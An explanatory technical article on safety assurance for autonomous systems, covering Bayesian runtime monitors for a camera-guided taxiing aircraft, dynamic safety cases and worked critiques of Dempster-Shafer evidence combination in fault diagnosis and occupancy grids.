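The claim counts as false once the probability of being outside the limits reaches 30%. The software turns the probability into a command to continue, slow down or stop, using this threshold and a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to run off the runway. Engineers chose 30% by judgement, to avoid both overruns and needless stops. If the software could only stop or continue, 30% would be the right threshold when a missed violation is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop.

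Under this threshold, the claim can hold even when the readings give no information about the aircraft's position. For readings unlike the data behind its tables, the dynamic network spreads probability evenly over the nine intervals, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. But two of the nine intervals then hold only 22% of the probability, which is below 30%, so the claim would still hold. A separate rule for very flat distributions would prevent this.

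### Testing the estimate

The researchers tested the method in a flight simulator, which supplies the true position. They varied the weather and the time of day, and used two versions of the steering network trained on different images. They built the Bayesian models from about 37,000 other images. The table compares the Bayesian model with a simple check that reports a violation whenever the steering network's own estimate exceeds 2 metres.

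| Steering network and test conditions | Violations caught by the network's own estimate | Violations caught by the Bayesian model | False alarms from the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| first, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| first, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| second, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| second, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 20% |

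The false alarm rate here is the share of cases within the limits that the model reported as violations. Under overcast skies at 12:15, the second network's own estimate missed 99% of the violations. The Bayesian model caught nearly all of them but had a false alarm rate of one in five.

Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results but say the validation is not exhaustive. They do not report how many violations each test contained. Catching all of ten violations, for example, would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The tests also check only the decision at the 30% threshold, so they do not show whether the aircraft is within the limits 95 times in 100 when the model gives that a 95% probability.

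He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, monitor the same task with a list of rules. They first use a simulator to find the conditions under which the system works. Each run takes about three minutes, so they use a statistical model to select the next one, and can focus on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. They take many of the rules' thresholds from the results, and a runtime monitor checks the rules on board. One rule is broken if the aircraft is already near the right edge and points further right for more than ten seconds.

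The simulations also showed that the steering network's success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. The resulting rule permits operation from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., which still includes half an hour of reduced performance.

The monitor built by He and Schumann can also switch between two steering networks. The first performs well overall but fails when dirt on the lens blocks certain parts of the image. The second is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears in those parts. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional backup takes over.

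None of the monitor's signals gives the aircraft's true position. He and Schumann add a navigation source such as GPS, but they treat its readings as unverified. Other rules detect outputs that freeze or jump. An error that grows smoothly during taxiing could pass both rules, and the paper does not measure how many failures the monitor misses.

### A safety case that changes

These monitors can stop an aircraft, but they do not change the argument that justified letting it taxi. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed connecting the monitors to that argument. A dynamic safety case contains the usual claims and evidence, plus monitors and rules for what to do when the evidence changes. Habli's slides about the proposal, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, illustrate the need for one with checklist pages from a Boeing 757 before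 and after pilots wrote notes on them, since a safety case that describes only the printed checklist does not describe how those pilots fly.

The method is a repeating cycle in which engineers identify doubts in the argument, monitor quantities relevant to them, analyse how the data affect confidence, and respond. For the taxiing aircraft, a doubt might be whether the steering network copes with shadows, and the monitored quantities might be the time of day and the offset. Habli gives two examples of automatic responses. If an assumption about traffic density proves false, the software removes the parts of the argument that depend on it. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

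Researchers disagree about how often a safety argument should change. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after the system enters service. Asaadi and colleagues take a middle position. They have the software update the numbers during a mission, but prefer to revise the argument at defined points between missions because arguments exist mainly to convince people.

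Later proposals focus on linking monitors to assumptions. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring confidence that the assumptions made during design still hold, because a guarantee lapses when its assumptions fail. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds labels to the assurance argument so that software can find which claims a failed assumption affects.

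Few organisations use such systems yet. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including the volume of live evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and the lack of common standards.

### One update with counts

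In their 2024 paper, Denney and Pai return to the taxiing aircraft, this time estimating how its risk changes over many taxi operations, perhaps across a fleet. Their "safety architecture" consists of linked bow-tie diagrams like the one in ReSonAte.

The example is set on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility. Threats include obscured centreline markings and a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the line. A barrier called "perception failover" should disengage the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. Emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

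In 32 flight tests, the failover worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai turn these counts into a beta distribution, a standard way to represent an unknown probability. Its two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures, so updating it only requires adding the new counts. After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft drift further before the failover acts, to reduce the aircraft's time on the runway. The failover then fails four times in ten taxi operations, judged by the original requirement. Keeping that requirement is essential because counting failures by the relaxed rule would hide the change.

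| Quantity | Before operation | After ten taxi operations |
|---|---|---|
| failover works | 24 of 32, or 75% | 30 of 42, or 71.4% |
| markings obscured | 10 of 200, or 5% | 14 of 210, or 6.7% |
| aircraft runs off the side, per taxi operation | 1.60 in 100,000 | 2.39 in 100,000 |

The probability that the markings are obscured and the failover also fails rises by 52%, from 1.25% (0.05 × 0.25) to 1.9% (0.0667 × 0.286). The overall risk rises slightly less, by 49%, because some of it comes from controller faults, whose probability stays the same. The risk is still "low" on the coarse scale that aviation authorities use, so the ratio gives an earlier warning than the category.

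If the operator then also delays emergency braking, the estimated risk rises to 24 in 100,000 and the category changes to "medium", even if no aircraft has left the runway. The new estimate is 15 times the approved baseline. The paper gives the ratio as about 10, but that is the increase over the previous estimate.

The example also counts the six uneventful operations inconsistently. It treats them as successes for the failover, which implies that the failover had to act, but also as operations in which the markings were visible, so this threat did not require it to act. If the markings were obscured only four times and the failover failed each time, the failover's estimated success rate should fall to 24 of 36, or 67%. The combined probability of obscured markings and a failed failover would then rise by 78% instead of 52%. If the markings were obscured all ten times, the increase would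 be 118%. Engineers therefore need to record how often a barrier had to act, as well as how often it failed.

A second difficulty is that the flight tests were done before the operator relaxed the failover. Adding the old and new counts assumes that both have the same success rate, although the calculation is meant to detect a change. If the relaxed failover works 60% of the time, the estimate will take about 64 operations to fall even to 65%. Halving the weight of the old tests would lower the estimate after the first ten operations to 69%. Someone has to judge the right weight, which depends on how much the change affected the barrier.

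Denney and Pai also set a safety performance indicator of at most two failed disengagements in ten operations. This is stricter than the tests justify. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would violate it in 47% of ten-operation periods. One that worked only half the time would stay within it in about 5% of periods, so staying within the threshold is some evidence that the failover works more often than that.

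Denney and Pai's prototype passes only the average probabilities through the safety architecture, leaving out the uncertainty around them, which they plan to add. They also acknowledge doubts about calculating the probability of very rare events, and suggest that comparing relative risks partly avoids the problem. Herd and Heinemann also update claims from runtime evidence, but they use opinions in subjective logic.

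### Choosing what to monitor

Monitoring only the data the aircraft already records may miss the weakest parts of the safety argument. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, instead go through the safety case element by element and ask what could prove each one wrong in operation. For each answer, they define what to monitor and what result should trigger a response. One claim in their example is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles on the road. A change to the vehicles after deployment could make this false, so they monitor it with a procedure for checking change reports.

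A large safety case can contain hundreds of such elements. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, use Dempster-Shafer theory to decide which claims need attention. Their case is a car feature for driving through construction zones. Experts give each lowest-level claim two scores from 0 to 1. "Decision" runs from rejection to acceptance, and "confidence" measures how much information supports that decision. The scores convert as follows:

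belief = decision − (1 − confidence) / 2

disbelief = (1 + confidence) / 2 − decision

uncertainty = 1 − confidence

For the claim that the car's steering and speed control variables are well defined, the experts gave a decision of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.4. These scores produce a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6. If the scores would make belief or disbelief negative, the method adjusts the decision so that the negative value becomes zero.

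The method then combines the values up the tree. When a claim needs all its subclaims, the method multiplies their beliefs together and does the same with their values of 1 minus disbelief. The top claim, that the car gets through construction zones without colliding or leaving the road, gets a belief of 0.02, a disbelief of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.44. This is the same decline that led Bloomfield and Rushby to restrict such multiplication to special cases. However, the choice of what to investigate depends on the five lowest-level claims, and three of them have an uncertainty above the chosen limit of 0.2.

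Engineers challenge those three claims with "defeaters", which are specific reasons for doubt. A defeater can contradict the claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or identify a condition under which the evidence would not support the claim. Engineers can settle some doubts with existing evidence or a new analysis. When they need data from the road, they define an SPI.

Even well-defined control variables may be inadequate if the controller reaches the limit of its output, so two SPIs measure how often the output hits its upper and lower limits. The third counts how often the car first detects an object too late. The fourth counts emergency manoeuvres in situations the car did not identify, which could reveal types of construction zone that the engineers had missed. Laxman and colleagues use placeholder thresholds and leave the collection of field data to future work, so the case shows how to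 find candidate SPIs but not whether they give useful warnings.

The selection rule also depends on uncertainty alone. If an expert rejects a claim with full confidence, its disbelief is 1 and its uncertainty is 0, which is below the limit. A team would presumably notice and repair such a claim, but a rule that also checked disbelief would not depend on the team noticing.

### When no alarm sounds

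Even a well-chosen monitor can raise no alarm either because the system is safe or because the monitor missed a problem. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy warn that without sufficient monitoring, evidence against a safety case can exist without the operator knowing. How strongly the absence of an alarm supports a claim depends on how likely the monitor was to raise one if the claim were false.

The taxiing results show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the centreline, under overcast skies at 12:15. A check on the second steering network's own estimate catches 1% of violations and gives no false alarms. If it is silent, the probability of a violation is

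0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.099

or 9.9%, so the silence is almost worthless. The Bayesian model catches 99% of violations and is silent in 80% of the cases within the limits. Its silence reduces the probability to

0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.0014

or 0.14%. Repeated silence from the weaker check would help only if its misses were independent. If the light causes them, the next image will probably produce the same error, and a hundred silent readings may be worth little more than one.

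Long silence is also limited as evidence because the monitor may be broken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claim is false and, independently, a 5% chance that its monitor does not work. A working monitor always detects a false claim within a year and never gives false alarms. After a silent year, the probability that the claim is false is 0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90), or 0.55%. Further silent years cannot reduce it, because the claim can now be false only if the monitor is broken. The silence also raises the probability that the monitor is broken from 5% to 5.5%.

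Engineers can reduce this remaining doubt by testing the monitor. They can feed it recorded violations, block part of the camera's view, and compare some taxi runs with an independent measurement of position. The tests need to cover the conditions in which the aircraft operates, because detection rates can change sharply, as they did in the simulator between clear skies at 11:45 and overcast skies at 12:15.

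## Two sources that contradict each other

When a taxiing aircraft's camera disagrees with an independent measurement of the aircraft's position, the software needs a way to set how much weight to give each. Dempster's rule would discard the contradictory support and rescale the rest. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, described a case in which the rule gives an absurd answer.

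### Zadeh's two doctors

Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions. The first gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Both doctors therefore consider a tumour very unlikely.

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second, and gives the product to the answers that the two sets have in common. For any non-empty set of answers A,

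m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K)

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for all pairs that have no answer in common. With the doctors' numbers, the products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| First doctor: tumour, 0.01 | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

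The conflict is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099, or 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, so the tumour gets a belief of 1. The result would be the same if each doctor had put the chance of a tumour at one in a million. If both had put it at zero, K would be 1 and the rule would give no answer, because it would divide by zero.

Ordinary probability gives the same answer as Dempster's rule here, so the example does not refute the rule. If the doctors start from equal probabilities for the three conditions and examine independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities for each condition and rescales the results. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99, and the tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01, the only product above zero.

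The trouble arises because each doctor gives zero mass to the other's favoured diagnosis. The first rules out concussion and the second rules out meningitis, so if neither can be wrong, the patient must have a tumour. If each doctor instead moves 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, multiplying and rescaling gives about 0.497 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.005 for the tumour.

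### Sources that can be wrong

Shafer's 1976 book included discounting, a simple way to allow for unreliable sources. Discounting multiplies every mass from a source by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to "any answer". Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, counts this among the features that attracted engineers to the theory.

If each doctor is 90% reliable, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for any of the three conditions, and the second doctor's masses change in the same way. The conflict falls to 0.81, and Dempster's rule now gives meningitis and concussion 0.469 each and the tumour 0.010, with 0.053 uncommitted.

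The figure of 90% is a guess, but the tumour stays unlikely over a wide range of guesses. Its mass is 0.015 if both doctors are 99% reliable and 0.057 if they are 99.9% reliable. It overtakes the other two diagnoses only when both reliabilities reach about 99.99%. The choice between meningitis and concussion is much more sensitive to these figures. If the first doctor is 99% reliable and the second 90%, meningitis gets 0.90 and concussion 0.08. When sources contradict each other this strongly, the result depends largely on the reliability figures, so those figures need to be supported by evidence.

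Discounting also shows why it can be right to discard conflict. Suppose two witnesses are each reliable 90% of the time, and one reports a red light while the other reports a green one. Before they spoke, there was a 0.81 chance that both were reliable. This 0.81 is the conflict that Dempster's rule discards, and the contradiction between the reports has ruled it out. The remaining possibilities are that only the first is reliable (0.09), only the second (0.09), or neither (0.01). Rescaling these gives 0.474, 0.474 and 0.053, the same values as Dempster's rule.

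Rolf Haenni argued in a related 2005 reply to Zadeh that the strange result came from how Zadeh had modelled the situation. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked calculation for a statistics program, builds on that reply. It treats the first doctor as choosing only between meningitis and tumour, and the second only between concussion and tumour. It also assumes that the patient has a condition named by at least one of them. Applied to this larger model, Dempster's rule assigns 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion". The tumour's plausibility is 0.02, compared with 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion.

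### Other ways to handle the conflict

Other researchers changed the rule itself. Their proposals differ mainly in where they put the 0.9999 that Dempster's rule discards:

- Ronald Yager moves it to "any answer".
- Didier Dubois and Henri Prade give each contradictory product to the combination of the two answers, so a clash between meningitis and concussion supports "meningitis or concussion".
- Philippe Smets leaves it on the empty set, which stands for "none of the listed answers", and does not rescale.
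- Catherine Murphy averages the two mass functions first and then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule.
- Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, favour a rule called PCR5, which divides each contradictory product between the two answers involved, in proportion to their masses.

On Zadeh's original numbers, without discounting, the rules give these masses:

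| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on any of the three |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on pairs that include tumour |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |

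All five avoid the confident diagnosis of a tumour, but each lacks a property that Dempster's rule has. With Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose a third doctor gives the same opinion as the first. If the software combines the two who disagree and then adds the third, meningitis gets 0.99. If it combines the two who agree and then adds the dissenter, meningitis gets 0, and 0.98 goes to "any of the three". The rule of Dubois and Prade has the same weakness, with 0.98 for meningitis in one order and 0 in the other. A monitor that updates its estimate as readings arrive could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same readings, depending on their order.

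Smets's rule gives the same result whatever order the sources are combined in, but it drops the assumption that one of the listed answers must be true. This can help in diagnosis because a large mass on the empty set may point to a fault that nobody listed. It may also mean that a source is unreliable or, in a map built from repeated scans, that an object has moved. However, if the software needs ordinary probabilities to make a decision, Smets's conversion divides by 1 minus the conflict, which makes the tumour certain again.

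The mass on the empty set is also an imperfect sign that sources contradict each other. Suppose two cameras both give 0.5 to red and 0.5 to amber. They agree completely, but the conflict is 0.5 because half of the products pair red with amber. With ten such cameras it reaches 0.998. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) proposes a rule that also takes into account how dissimilar the mass functions are. By that standard, Zadeh's doctors are a cause for concern and the ten identical cameras are not.

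Murphy's averaging violates the principle that a source with no information should not change the result. When the first doctor's opinion is combined with that of someone who puts all the mass on "any of the three", Dempster's rule leaves meningitis at 0.99, but Murphy's rule reduces it to 0.74. PCR5 ignores an uninformative source, but with more than two sources its result can depend on the order in which they are combined. Both rules also make a severe disagreement look like an even choice between two diagnoses, so an engineer who saw only the result would not know that the sources had conflicted.

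Dezert, Tchamova and Han, who are critics of Dempster's rule, tested it with a circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. Three lamps represent the three diagnoses. One branch of the circuit sends 32.5 milliamps through the first lamp, the other sends 32.5 through the second, and each sends 3.6 through the third. With both branches on, the lamps receive 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or about 45%, 45% and 10% of the total. They conclude that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature, since it predicts that the third lamp gets all the current. But currents from two branches add up, so each lamp's share was bound to be an average of its shares in the two branches. The circuit has no unknown true state for the branches to provide evidence about, so it cannot show how to combine such evidence.

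### When one source has no effect

An engineer could avoid extreme conflicts like the one in Zadeh's example by not using Dempster's rule whenever K is high. Dezert, Wang and Tchamova argued in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2012) that this would not be enough, because the rule can ignore an informative source even when the conflict is low.

Their argument works for a traffic light. Suppose a camera gives 0.6 to red and 0.4 to "red or amber". A second source, such as a radio message from the junction, gives 0.5 to "red or amber", 0.1 to green and 0.4 to any colour. The conflict is only 0.1. The other products give red 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "red or amber" 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing both by 0.9 gives the camera's original masses, 0.6 and 0.4.

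Now suppose the second source gives 0.9 to green and 0.05 each to "red or amber" and "any colour". The conflict rises to 0.9, the products shrink to 0.06 and 0.04, and dividing them by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The result is the same even though the second source has changed from mild doubt to near-certainty that the light is green.

Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source. Because the camera gives green a plausibility of zero, that plausibility stays at zero however many other sources report green. Tchamova and Dezert consider this incompatible with treating the sources as equally reliable.

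Tchamova and Dezert reject the obvious defence of the rule because it means treating one source's partial knowledge as absolute truth and then adjusting the other source to fit. The defence is that if the camera is right that green is impossible, the only open question is whether the light is red or amber. The second source cannot help answer that, since none of its mass favours one of those colours over the other.

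The defence is correct about what the numbers mean, but real sensors seldom justify such numbers. Discounting answers most of this objection. If the camera is treated as 90% reliable and the second source is not discounted, green gets 0.01 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The second source now affects the result, and its effect grows with the strength of its evidence. A safety engineer can therefore keep Dempster's rule but should not let any fallible sensor assign an answer a plausibility of exactly zero. Limiting the conflict, K, would not catch the mistake, because K was only 0.1 in the first case.

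### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between sources can mislead as well. Suppose a report gives a belief of 0.6 that a brake is working and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. A second, independent report gives the same masses. Dempster's rule leaves the question open only if both reports do, so the combined belief is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

The formula is much older than the theory. Shafer traces it to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who used it for witnesses reporting the same event.

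If the second report is a copy of the first, the belief should stay at 0.6, but the calculation still gives 0.84. Ten identical reports would give 0.9999. The rule cannot detect the copying because it uses only the masses, which are the same whether the reports come from two inspections or one. Shafer requires the sources to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and somebody has to judge whether they do.

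Critics objected that probability theory at least defines independence, whereas Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesian updating needs the same kind of judgement, since mathematics alone cannot settle whether to treat two observations as independent. The reply is fair, but it means that neither method prevents a safety case from counting one test twice when it is cited under different names.

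Engineers can often fix the problem by modelling what the sources share separately. Suppose two programs analyse images from one camera. The camera gives a usable image 75% of the time, and each program interprets a usable image reliably 80% of the time, so the belief in each program's report is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the reports agree, treating them as independent gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But both depend on the camera, so the correct belief is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72. Adding more programs could not raise it above 0.75, the probability that the image is usable.

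When nobody can separate out the evidence that two sources share, another option is a rule that ignores repetition. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule so that combining a report with itself changes nothing. The drawback is that when two independent reports happen to give the same masses, their agreement adds no support either.

A shared prior can also cause double counting, with the opposite effect. Suppose a fault has a prior probability of 1%, and two independent monitors each give a warning that would raise it to 10% on its own. Bayes' rule puts the probability of a fault after both warnings at 55%. If the engineers enter the two 10% figures into Dempster's rule as masses, with 0.9 on "no fault" each time, the result is

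0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.012

or 1.2%. The rule interprets each warning as strong evidence that there is no fault, because each 10% already includes the low prior. Dezert, Tchamova and Han point out that the two methods agree on ordinary probabilities only if the prior is uniform. Otherwise, each source should supply only what its own evidence adds, and the prior should enter once.

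### A railway fault diagnosed both ways

The doctors in Zadeh's example have made-up opinions and no background knowledge. *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis* (Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter, 2017) compares the two methods on a more realistic problem, diagnosing faults in railway track circuits. A track circuit detects trains by sending a current along the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels short the circuit, so the current at the receiver drops and the signalling system treats that section of track as occupied. If the rails conduct poorly, the section appears occupied even when it is empty, which delays trains.

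In the example, the section has a conductance problem caused by either a mechanical rail defect or an electrical disturbance. The engineers know how each fault usually behaves:

- A rail defect grows exponentially with a probability of 0.85 and never affects other sections.
- An electrical disturbance is always abrupt or intermittent, and with a probability of 0.7 it also affects other sections of the same track.

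One report gives 0.3 to an intermittent problem and 0.7 to a problem that is not intermittent. A second report gives 1 to a problem that is either abrupt or intermittent. A third piece of evidence gives 0.8 to the problem also affecting other sections of the same track.

The Bayesian model needs a full table of probabilities, so the researchers give the two faults equal priors and divide the rail defect's missing 0.15 equally among the other three patterns over time. An abrupt or intermittent problem is then ten times as likely under an electrical disturbance as under a rail defect, and the evidence about other sections is 5.9 times as likely. Together, these ratios give odds of 59 to 1 in favor of an electrical disturbance, or a probability of 0.983.

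The Dempster-Shafer model can leave belief undecided where the evidence has gaps. The evidence about time gives 0.85 to an electrical disturbance and leaves 0.15 undecided, while the evidence about other sections gives 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided. The combined belief in an electrical disturbance is 1 − 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.97, with 0.03 undecided, which is nearly the same as the other method's result.

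Verbert and colleagues then change one rule, so that an electrical disturbance is always intermittent and never abrupt:

| | Bayesian model | Dempster-Shafer model |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | electrical 0.983, rail defect 0.017 | electrical 0.97, undecided 0.03 |
| Modified case | electrical 0.985, rail defect 0.015 | electrical 0.718, rail defect 0.052, undecided 0.022, conflict 0.207 |

An electrical disturbance is still the leading diagnosis under both methods, but its probability rises slightly in the Bayesian model, while the Dempster-Shafer model shows a conflict. Verbert and colleagues suggest that such a conflict may mean that some evidence is unreliable or that the real fault is missing from the list of possible faults. A maintenance team might then inspect the circuit before replacing anything.

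A small part of the difference comes from how the researchers translated the first report. The Bayesian model spreads the 0.7 for "not intermittent" evenly over linear, exponential and abrupt problems. When the second report excludes linear and exponential problems, their shares drop to zero, and intermittent leads abrupt by 9 to 7. The Dempster-Shafer model moves the whole 0.7 to abrupt, which an electrical disturbance can no longer explain. Even if the Bayesian model also used 0.7 for abrupt and 0.3 for intermittent, it would still give an electrical disturbance a probability of 0.973.

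The reported conflict is also too low. The researchers process the evidence about time using Dempster's rule with rescaling, which discards a conflict of 0.595. They switch to Smets's version only for the last combination, which gives the reported 0.207. Without the earlier rescaling, the final conflict would be 0.679 and the mass on an electrical disturbance only 0.291. Rescaling at every step would have put 0.91 on an electrical disturbance and shown no conflict. An engineer who wants to use conflict as a warning has to record it at each step, before rescaling removes it.

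The example has no known true fault, so it cannot show which method diagnoses better. Verbert and colleagues recommend the Bayesian model when the information is nearly complete and consistent, because both methods then give similar answers and the Bayesian model is easier to understand and faster to run. The Bayesian model needs four conditional probabilities to relate one yes-or-no fault to one yes-or-no symptom, while a mass function may need 15 values. They consider the Dempster-Shafer result more informative when knowledge is incomplete or the sources conflict, but whether that justifies the extra work depends on how serious a wrong diagnosis would be.

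## Mapping free and occupied space in an automated car

An automated car has to combine evidence about thousands of small patches of ground several times a second. When a new reading contradicts an old one, a sensor may be wrong, or something may have just moved onto that patch, such as a pedestrian.

Many driving systems map free and occupied space with an occupancy grid, which divides the ground around the car into square cells, often 10 to 50 centimetres wide, and estimates whether each cell is free or occupied. Alberto Elfes described grids in 1989 that store one probability per cell. An evidential occupancy grid instead gives each cell a mass function, with one mass for "free", one for "occupied" and one for "free or occupied", which engineers call "unknown". According to *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021), a vehicle called Caroline used evidential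 grids in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars.

### From a laser return to masses

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to come back. If a pulse returns from 12 metres away, the cell at 12 metres probably contains something, and the cells the pulse crossed on the way are probably free. The pulse gives no information about the cells behind the object, so all their mass stays on "unknown".

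In *Environment Perception Using Grid Occupancy Estimation with Belief Functions*, Dezert, Moras and Pannetier assign a mass of 0.8 to "occupied" for a cell with a return and 0.6 to "free" for a cell that a pulse crossed, with the rest assigned to "unknown" in both cases. A lower value for "free" makes sense because a narrow beam can pass through a cell and miss a thin post in it. Engineers can also base the masses on measured error rates. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) calculates them from how often the sensor reports an occupied cell as free and a free cell as occupied.

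Radar can also measure speed, which allows a finer division. *Radar-based Dynamic Occupancy Grid Mapping and Object Detection* (2020) uses separate masses for free space, stationary obstacles, moving obstacles, obstacles that could be either, and unknown.

The software then shifts and rotates each scan to match the car's current position on the map, and combines it with the existing masses cell by cell, usually using Dempster's rule. Comparing two cells shows what the extra mass adds. No pulse has reached the first, and the second has had one reading of "occupied" and one of "free", each with a mass of 0.8.

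| Cell | Free | Occupied | Unknown | Probability of "occupied" in an ordinary grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| one reading each way | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

An ordinary occupancy grid starts every cell at a 0.5 probability of being occupied, and two equally strong, opposite readings return a cell to that value. If a cell is at 0.5 because an obstacle hides it, the car might slow down until it can see around the obstacle. If the cell is at 0.5 because its readings conflict, it is already in view, and the car needs to find out why the readings disagree.

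An ordinary grid can make the same distinction if it also counts the readings for each cell. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) tested such a grid in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*. The count did not improve the occupancy estimates, but it does distinguish a cell with no readings from one with ten.

### One cell, two scans

Suppose earlier scans have given a cell a mass of 0.8 on "free" and 0.2 on "unknown". A new scan then gives 0.7 to "occupied" and 0.3 to "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies the masses:

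- free: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- occupied: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- unknown: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- conflict: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Dividing the first three by 1 − 0.56 gives 0.55 for "free", 0.32 for "occupied" and 0.14 for "unknown". The cell still counts as free, although the latest scan detected something in it.

That result would be reasonable if both readings described the same moment, but the old evidence becomes less relevant as time passes. Engineers therefore discount it before each new scan. If discounting halves the old evidence, the cell starts with 0.4 on "free" and 0.6 on "unknown". The conflict drops to 0.28, and the result is 0.58 for "occupied", 0.17 for "free" and 0.25 for "unknown".

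Ageing matters more when a cell has a long history. Suppose a lidar makes ten scans a second, and for ten seconds each scan has given a cell a mass of 0.6 for "free". If a pedestrian then steps into the cell and each scan gives 0.8 to "occupied", Dempster's rule needs 57 scans before "occupied" has more mass than "free". A car at 50 km/h covers 79 metres in those 5.7 seconds. If the software ages the cell by moving 5% of the old mass to "unknown" before every scan, "occupied" leads after two scans, however long the cell was free.

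Ordinary grids have the same problem, because Bayes' rule also accumulates old readings. Many grids limit the problem by capping how certain a cell can become. Berlenko and Krinkin use a cap and default sensor settings with which six "occupied" readings are enough to outweigh any earlier readings.

Dezert and colleagues simulated an object crossing one cell, with 10,000 runs for each setting. They compared Dempster's rule and an ordinary Bayesian grid with PCR6, which is the same as PCR5 when it combines two sources:

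| Sensor errors | Method | Ageing per scan | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Dempster | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| none | Dempster | none | 60% | 32% |
| none | Bayesian | none | 65% | 24% |
| none | PCR6 | none | 10% | 6% |
| 15% missed, 30% false | Dempster | 5% | 8% | 32% |
| 15% missed, 30% false | Dempster | none | 27% | 66% |
| 15% missed, 30% false | PCR6 | none | 8% | 29% |

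PCR6 did as well without ageing as Dempster's rule did with it. It returns part of the conflict to "occupied" at every scan, so two returns at 0.8 can outweigh any number of earlier scans. The last three rows show the drawback of reacting so quickly. When the sensor gave false alarms 30% of the time, both fast methods also had false alarm rates of about 30%, so combining scans removed almost no false alarms.

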